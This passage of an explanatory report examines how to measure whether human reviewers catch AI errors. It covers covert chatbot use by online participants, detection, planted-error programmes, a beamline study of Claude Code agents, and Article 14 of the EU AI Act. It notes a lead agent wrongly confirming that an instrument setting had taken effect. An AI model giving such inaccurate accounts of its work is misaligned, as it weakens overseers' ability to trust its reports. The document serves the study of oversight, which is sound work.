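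| Gordon and colleagues | Automated respondents | Nine other platforms | 1% or less |
| Chen and colleagues | People or agents that failed tests for AI | Seven platforms | 6–41% |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers who had ever noticed AI use | Various | 44% |

Most of these figures can be true at once. A person who uses ChatGPT in one study out of a hundred is counted in the 68% of workers but adds very little to the 1% of submissions. The studies that found rates of 8% and 9% also looked at written answers, which a chatbot can produce easily. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of every kind. MTurk has a high rate of AI use whichever method researchers use to measure it, so a test of human oversight should recruit elsewhere.

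Asking people whether they used AI probably undercounts those who did. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied it, including five whom the researchers had flagged.

### Whether checking for errors invites more AI use

Participants may use AI more in a study of error detection than in the average study. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 52% involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning, which reviewing also requires. About 53% involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so replacing text boxes with approve and reject buttons does not stop participants from using chatbots.

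These are shares of the assisted submissions, and the researchers did not report how common such tasks were among all submissions. ChatGPT contributed to about 2.6% of knowledge or reasoning submissions if they made up a fifth of all submissions (0.52% divided by 0.2), or 5.2% if they made up a tenth. AI use was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks.

The time needed for each judgement probably has a large effect on whether participants use AI. Someone who can check an invoice in 20 seconds saves no time by uploading it to a chatbot. Participants in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent roughly six to eleven minutes on each task with a silent defect, and a similar study online would give people a much stronger reason to ask AI for help. Questions that participants cannot answer alone would do the same.

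Paying participants for accuracy could make them more or less likely to use AI to answer. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, it made people less likely to ask the AI for advice. But someone who believes a chatbot is better at the task has more reason to use it when a right answer earns a bonus.

### How much AI answers change the catch rate

Suppose that an AI makes a share q of the judgements on wrong outputs, that people catch a share h of the errors they judge themselves, and that the AI catches a share a. Then

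observed catch rate = (1 − q)h + qa

and the result is off by q(a − h). The table uses a human catch rate of 40% and an AI catch rate of 95%.

| Share of judgements made by AI (q) | Observed catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% |
| 1% | 40.6% |
| 5% | 42.8% |
| 20% | 51.0% |
| 84% | 86.2% |

At 1%, the error is about half a percentage point, which is too small to matter in almost any study. At 20%, it is 11 points, enough to make a poor review process look much better than it is. (The share of judgements is usually lower than the share of assisted submissions. In 40% of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues classified as assisted, the person had only one exchange with ChatGPT.)

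If participants in both groups use AI equally often, the measured difference between two review screens shrinks. Asher and colleagues estimated from simulations that undetected AI use by about 9% of participants can reduce a study's effects by 10% and increase the number of participants it needs by up to 30%.

If participants use AI more on one screen than on another, the comparison between the screens can be reversed. Suppose people catch 40% of errors on a company's old screen and 35% on a new, more tedious one, while a chatbot catches 95% on either. If people use the chatbot for 1% of their judgements on the old screen and, because of the tedium, for 20% on the new one, the observed catch rates are 40.6% and 47%, and the company would adopt the worse screen.

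How often an AI catches errors depends on the errors. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a clause from each of three real contracts and asked multiple-choice questions about what the clause had said. Ordinary people on Prolific were right 55% of the time, lawyers about 59%, and AI models 88%. If the Prolific participants had secretly used AI for a fifth of their answers, their score would have risen to about 62%. But on one follow-up question, about the price a buyer owed for surplus bottles, the AI was wrong in all 84 attempts while many people answered correctly, so AI help would have lowered the human score.

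Something similar could happen with AI errors. A chatbot will easily detect that 1,480 has become 1,840, but it may repeat a misreading that another language model made. Using real AI errors instead of planted ones could reduce the inflation or turn it into an underestimate.

Participants who use AI may also differ from the rest. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged for AI use scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. But those Xu and Malkin flagged did worse on a simple multiple-choice comprehension question (67% right, compared with 91%), possibly because they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

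Removing AI users does not necessarily correct the catch rate either. Suppose they make 20% of the judgements and would have caught only 10% of the errors without AI. If the whole group would have caught 34% without AI, the measured rate could still be 51% with the AI users included and 40% with them removed.

### What detection can and can't do

Researchers can detect some AI use, but the invoice test gives them little evidence of it. Rilla and colleagues found that no single check identified all nine of their agents, and that written answers distinguished agents from people best. Prolific's optional detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions. Arbel and Hoffman ran detection software on 456 written comments from their participants, and it classified every one as human. This suggests that people wrote the comments, but the main results came from multiple-choice answers,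 which the software could not assess.

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) tests a method that does not need long written answers. The researchers asked 11 questions on which people tend to show well-known biases, and trained a classifier on the answers of 914 people and 13 AI systems. In tests on AI systems left out of the training data, the classifier rated a random AI as more AI-like than a random person about 99% of the time. The figure for Westwood's agent was 98%. The method could help identify automated respondents, but it would miss a person who answers those questions alone and then asks a chatbot about the invoices.

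Even a good detector wrongly flags many people when automated respondents are rare. Suppose it identifies 95% of automated respondents and wrongly flags 2% of people. In a study with ten automated respondents and 990 people, it would flag nine or ten automated respondents and about 20 people. As with attention checks, researchers should therefore report results both with and without exclusions, and be slow to refuse payment.

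Because so few people account for most AI use, checking a worker's record across many studies may be more effective than checking each answer, but only the platform has the records to do this. Sehgal and colleagues found a 1.0% rate of AI use, which would have fallen to 0.4% without the top 5% of users.

Asking participants not to use AI costs nothing, but the evidence that it works is weak. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people they asked for AI use, compared with four of the 50 who took the ordinary survey, a difference that could easily be chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites work in which up to 24% of participants used AI after researchers had asked them not to. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that asking might even give people the idea of using it.

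### What a person catches alone and with tools

AI help may be part of a reviewer's normal work rather than contamination. For example, a programmer may ask a second AI to review code written by the first, and an accounts department may have software that flags unusual totals. If a company's reviewers use such tools, an experiment that forbids them doesn't measure how well those reviewers catch errors at work. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers need to specify what they are studying, because AI use may sometimes be part of how people normally respond.

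Studies of human oversight can measure two rates. The unaided catch rate is the share of errors a person catches alone, and the tool-aided catch rate is the share they catch with a particular AI tool. A company needs the unaided rate if its reviewers aren't allowed to show confidential documents to another AI, or if it relies on reviewers to catch errors that AI systems have in common. It needs the tool-aided rate if reviewers will have the tool every day.

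| Design | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Kiosk or supervised session with no AI available | Unaided catch rate |
| Online experiment that forbids AI but cannot prevent it | Unaided catch rate, mixed with an unknown amount of AI help |
| Online experiment that allows any AI | Catch rate with an unknown mix of tools |
| Experiment that supplies one AI tool and records its use | Tool-aided catch rate for that tool |
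| Random assignment to work with or without the tool, with other AI unavailable | Both rates, and the difference the tool makes |

The complementarity study by Xu and colleagues allowed AI tools but told participants not to rely on them exclusively, so its human scores belong in the third row.

An extra AI tool does not always help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced, which is a form of error-checking. Teams with AI help did better than teams led by AI, but no better than human-only teams. A company should therefore measure what share of errors reviewers catch with the tool, because it can't assume that a reviewer with a 95% accurate tool will catch 95% of them.

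Researchers who want to measure both rates in the same people need to consider which to measure first. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who never had the assistant.

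Part of that gap probably came from the researchers' exclusion rule. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without the assistant and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's basic skill before providing the assistant, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. This still suggests that measuring the unaided rate after people have used the tool would understate their earlier ability. A company may want that lower figure if it needs to know how people perform when the tool breaks down.

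A kiosk is a good way to measure the unaided rate without an experimenter, because the researchers control the equipment and a camera can confirm that a real person took part. A participant could still use AI by photographing the screen with a phone, but the recording would probably show this.

Testing people at a kiosk gives up the scale that makes online experiments attractive. A company could instead run its main study online and give the same invoices to a smaller group at a kiosk, to check whether the online catch rate is suspiciously high. Detecting a rise from 40% to 51% would take about 320 people in each setting. At eight people a week, the UCI kiosk would have needed 40 weeks to test that many. Even then, a gap between the settings could come from differences in attention or motivation as well as from AI use.

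## From the experiment to reviewers at work

Suppose a company runs the invoice test at a kiosk, with no chatbots available, and students catch 50% of the wrong totals in ten minutes. The company's reviewers have checked invoices for years and have seen the AI get thousands of totals right. Their mistakes can cost the company money, and on an ordinary day they aren't in a study. Each of these differences could change the catch rate, and not all in the same direction.

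### The cash machine and the account page

The busy cash machine that Berg and colleagues imagined as their ideal setting would close several of these gaps. Its customers would be unaware of the study and more varied, and they would be doing a more security-critical task, entering a PIN, in an everyday setting. The machine also already has a keypad, a screen, a speaker, a camera and artificial light.

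The researchers did not spell out the ethical and logistical obstacles, but some are obvious. A customer who mistypes a PIN several times because of flashing lights may lose the use of the card, and banks are unlikely to let researchers distract their customers. The experiment would also mostly count failures to enter a PIN. To test whether customers catch errors, the researchers would have to make the machine display something wrong, such as a request to confirm a withdrawal of 200 dollars when the customer had asked for 20.

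UCI researchers later came fairly close to this ideal with CAPTCHAs. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added Google's reCAPTCHA to a web page where people created accounts for the university's computing school or recovered their passwords. Over 13 months, they timed 9,141 CAPTCHAs and matched most of them to 3,625 people, none of whom knew about the study. Without recruiting anyone, they gained about 280 new participants a month, compared with 34 a month in the light study at the kiosk.

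The researchers did need an organisation to give them access. Google's lawyers refused them its worldwide data, and they thought it would be very hard to persuade any other organisation to add CAPTCHAs to its service. Their own school's IT department agreed to do so, which meant the participants were again mostly UCI students. The study also measured speed and gave participants no chance to approve something wrong.

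*Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"* (Searles and Tsudik, 2023) reports solving times that are useful for judging how realistic a paid study is. In an experiment with 1,000 people on MTurk, half only solved CAPTCHAs, while the other half created accounts and solved the same CAPTCHAs along the way. The CAPTCHAs took 26.7% longer on average in the account task, so the setting probably affected how long people took.

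For the simplest CAPTCHA, a single checkbox, people in the experiment took an average of about 3.1 seconds when they only had to solve it and 4.9 seconds when they were also creating an account. People who created real accounts at UCI took 1.96 seconds, so the task that looked more realistic gave times further from those in real use. The gap has several possible causes, since students may be faster than MTurk workers and the researchers in both studies had to guess which times belonged to the checkbox. Even so, adding a story about an accounts department to the invoice test may not bring its catch rate any closer to the one at work.

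### Hiding the check inside another task

In *Real humans, simulated attacks*, a talk on security research, Cranor compares three ways to study people under attack. Researchers can watch real activity and wait for real attacks, but attacks may be rare, and researchers control very little. They can give people an imaginary security task with a simulated attack, but people may then be more alert than usual. Or they can give people a task unrelated to security and simulate an attack during it.

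Cranor describes an experiment that is very close to the invoice test. On MTurk, 661 people played an accountant who had to update the social security numbers of 30 employees. Before each update, they compared two fingerprints, which are short codes or pictures that identify an encryption key. One of the 30 comparisons was an attack, in which the fingerprints differed. No type of fingerprint worked very well, and people missed most of the attacks when the fingerprints were pictures of unicorns. Checking was a chore on the way to another goal, as it often is at work, but the participants knew the employees were imaginary.

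A laboratory study of phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to steal passwords, hid its purpose better. Participants thought the study was about online shopping. They bought paper clips from Amazon, answered some questions, then checked their email for the receipt. They found a fake message there asking them to approve a delay to the order. Most fell for it. One participant later said that the address, amazonaccounts.net, was "a genuine address".

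The invoice test could use this method. Participants could believe they were trying out accounting software, with the AI's total as one of several things to confirm before paying a supplier. This would make them less suspicious of the totals. They would still know they were in a study, and Cranor notes that people in such studies are doing what the researchers told them to do.

### Expertise and months on the job

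Whether strangers can stand in for professionals depends largely on how hard the output is to judge. The table shows hypothetical catch rates for lay people and experts who all reject 10% of correct outputs.

| Output to check | Lay d′ | Expert d′ | Lay catch rate | Expert catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice total | 2.0 | 2.3 | 76% | 85% |
| Analysis of X-ray data | 0.2 | 1.5 | 14% | 59% |

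Anyone who can read an invoice can compare two totals, so a study with lay people gives a fair idea of how well accounts clerks catch errors. Lay people who review the X-ray analysis catch hardly more errors than they would by rejecting outputs at random. A study with them could not even show which of two review screens is better, because they would not understand the evidence on either one.

As AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes that anybody can see, and people use it for more specialised work, so more of the remaining errors resemble those in the second row of the table. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for this, since advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did. But expertise helps only as long as experts can judge the output. In the contract study by Arbel and Hoffman, lawyers did barely better than ordinary people, and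 AI models did far better than both. For some tasks, the choice of reviewer may matter less than whether any person can check the output.

Time on the job can help or hurt reviewers' performance. Reviewers learn where the AI tends to go wrong, and they get faster. On the UCI account page, the average checkbox time fell from 2.02 seconds on the first attempt to 1.56 on the tenth, although the second figure covers only 112 people, who may not be typical. But Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise overseers need, because they practise less and often get no feedback on their mistakes. They add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

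Missing feedback can also produce too much trust. If an AI gets 1% of totals wrong and a reviewer catches 40% of those, the reviewer sees an error rate of

0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4%.

To this reviewer, the AI looks more than twice as reliable as it is. If the reviewer then relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, the visible error rate falls to 0.2% and the AI looks even more reliable. When the reviewer rejects a correct total, a colleague will probably point out the mistake. Over several months, the reviewer hears about most of the false rejections but few of the missed errors. A ten-minute session is too short for a participant to experience this.

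Researchers can imitate part of reviewers' experience at work by showing participants a long run of correct outputs first, or by testing the same people every week. Cranor describes a follow-up study in which warning dialogs that made people swipe or type before continuing still worked after many exposures. A review screen should have to pass the same kind of test.

A stranger's catch rate therefore can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum for a professional's. Strangers lack expertise and face no real consequences, which probably makes their rate too low, but they are also fresh and know they are in a study, which probably makes it too high. A company could find out which effect is larger by giving the same test to its own reviewers. With only a dozen reviewers, though, it would need to show each one many wrong outputs, which is easier over months of ordinary work than in one session.

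### A scientist and a team of AI agents

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) describe an expert overseeing AI during real physics experiments. In three sessions totalling more than 50 hours, one scientist guided a team of AI agents built on Claude Code at a beamline, a station where scientists direct intense X-rays at a sample. A lead agent divided up the work, and specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots.

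Afterwards, an AI audited all the messages and listed every correction, with who had made the error and who had caught it first.

| Session | Specialist agents' errors caught by the scientist | Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| 2 | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| 3 | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

These percentages are shares of the errors that somebody caught, not catch rates. Nobody planted errors or checked all of the agents' work, so the number of errors that everyone missed is unknown. If the specialist agents made another 43 errors in the third session that nobody caught, the scientist would have caught 15 out of 100.

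The figures can also make the scientist look worse than a catch rate would, because only the first to catch an error got credit and the agents were often quicker. In the third session, the specialist agents corrected 17 of their 57 errors themselves. The scientist caught 15 of the other 40, or 38%, and might have caught some of the remaining 25 if an agent hadn't caught them first. Some errors were also trivial. Between 32% and 41% of all corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement, and nothing needed fixing.

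The rise from 12% to 26% is weak evidence that the scientist got better at oversight. It is borderline on a simple statistical test, and the third session involved a different kind of analysis. The audit also made some mistakes. When two OpenAI models checked all 392 corrections, one confirmed 84% of the audit's accounts of who did what, and the other 79%. With only 15 catches, a few wrong attributions would change the result noticeably.

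The individual cases are more informative. In one, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres. The scientist looked at a plot and saw that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, so the setting had not taken effect. The scientist also noticed that the agents had fitted orientations to data without valid peaks. A participant from Prolific could hardly have caught the second error, and might not have known that the first one mattered. (The agents caught errors by the scientist too, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.)

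These recordings could be used for an unattended experiment. Researchers could take plots and messages from the sessions, include some with known errors, and send them to other beamline scientists to judge at their own desks. This would measure experts' catch rate and false rejection rate, though without the pressure of a live session on a scarce instrument.

### Planting errors in real work

Two established practices test employees with false targets during their ordinary work. In simulated phishing, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and records who clicks the link, who enters a password and who reports the message. In threat image projection, airport software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the software records a hit or a miss and reveals that the weapon was not real.

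Both methods test people doing their actual jobs, but the scores depend on how convincing the fakes are. Staff look more careful when a phishing email is clumsy than when it convincingly promises a holiday bonus, and the false promise may also leave them angry with their employer. If an inserted weapon looks pasted in, screeners can learn to spot the pasting. A click rate also doesn't measure false rejections, so an employee who ignores every email will never fail.

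A company could do the same with AI output by mixing a few wrong totals into its reviewers' queue. Suppose ten reviewers each check 120 invoices an hour for eight hours a day, and the company plants one wrong total per reviewer per day, or 200 over 20 working days. If the reviewers catch half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 43% to 57%. At 30 seconds per invoice, checking the planted ones takes 100 minutes of the reviewers' time in total. If the AI gets 1% of totals wrong, the planted errors raise the error rate to only about 1.1%, so the low-prevalence effect distorts the results much less than in tests with frequent errors.

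The method could work for coding agents too. Anthropic tested hired testers with planted commands, for which the right answers were known. It also has approval logs from real users, but no known right answers to check their decisions against. A company could test real users against known answers by occasionally showing its own programmers a fake dangerous command that runs nothing if they approve it. It would have to repeat the test whenever the approval process changed. For example, if an automated check took over most of the prompts, reviewing the rest would be a different task from the one Anthropic's testers faced.

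Planted errors measure a team much more reliably than one person, so a company that punished reviewers for a single bad month would often punish the wrong ones. After a month, each reviewer has seen only 20 planted errors. If the pass mark is 12, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run will fail in about 11% of months, and one who catches 50% will pass in about 25%.

### Consent, debriefing and removing the errors

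Covert studies need an ethical justification because people cannot consent to a study they don't know about. For the account page study, Searles and colleagues filed two extra documents with the university's ethics board, one on deception or incomplete disclosure and one asking the board to waive or alter the usual consent. The board approved both. After the study, the researchers emailed every participant to explain it.

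The email also told participants that the researchers had looked up information about them. A program had searched the university's public directory for each person's subject and year of study. The risk of harm was small, and a CAPTCHA on an account page is not unusual. But the paper's discussion of ethics does not mention offering to delete participants' data, which would have restored some of the choice they had lost.

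Debriefing, which means explaining a study to participants afterwards, is harder when no experimenter is present to see that someone is upset or has misunderstood. Participants may also leave early. In a follow-up to the CAPTCHA experiment on MTurk, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) did so. If researchers explain a deception only on the last page, anyone who leaves early will go on believing it. An unattended study should therefore also send the explanation by message and name a person who will answer questions. At a cash machine, only the bank would know how to contact the customers.

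Employees may also not feel free to refuse a study that their manager wants. The fairest approach is probably to announce the programme without saying which outputs are fake. This may make reviewers more careful. If the company plants errors permanently, the extra care does not distort the result, because the measured catch rate is that of the system the company runs. If it stops after a month, reviewers may become less careful again, and the measured rate will then be too high.

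Agreement from the staff does not protect anyone else. In the example with 200 planted errors, reviewers approve 100 wrong totals. If each of these is too high by 360 dollars and goes through, the company overpays by 36,000 dollars. The payment system should therefore refuse any planted invoice whatever the reviewer decides, so that nobody has to remember to take it out later. The reviewer should also find out straight after rejecting one, before calling the supplier to complain. (Immediate feedback can change how people review, so the company might give it only for rejections, or delay it until the end of the shift if no supplier could be affected.)

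Some errors are too dangerous to plant in live work. A false mark on a patient's scan could delay treatment even if the software removed it a minute later, because the radiologist would have spent that minute on it. Old scans with known diagnoses are safer, as long as the hospital keeps them apart from current patients' records. At the beamline, a planted error could waste scarce time or damage a sample, so recorded sessions would be better there too.

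### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the article sets no minimum catch rate. The risks include those from misuse that a company could reasonably foresee, according to the draft quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022). Overseers must be able to understand the system, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) quotes near-final wording under which these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", so they can differ from one system to another.

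Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but this can't replace a measure of performance, because a reviewer can be fully aware of the bias and still miss most errors. The only number in the article is the number of reviewers required for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. If each reviewer independently misses half of the false matches, a quarter of the false matches will get past both. More will get past both if the same faces tend to fool both reviewers.

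The EU changed the timetable in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, partly so that companies would have the necessary standards before they had to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as adjustments to deadlines and supervision that keep the Act's risk-based approach.

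It is still unclear how anyone will test whether human oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) considers options that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a reject button and has attended a course on automation bias, but measuring how often the reviewer presses the button when the AI is wrong requires an experiment or planted errors. European standards bodies are still writing the standards that should turn the Act's requirements into concrete procedures. Unless those standards include a required catch rate, each company will have to decide how many missed errors are too many and defend that decision.
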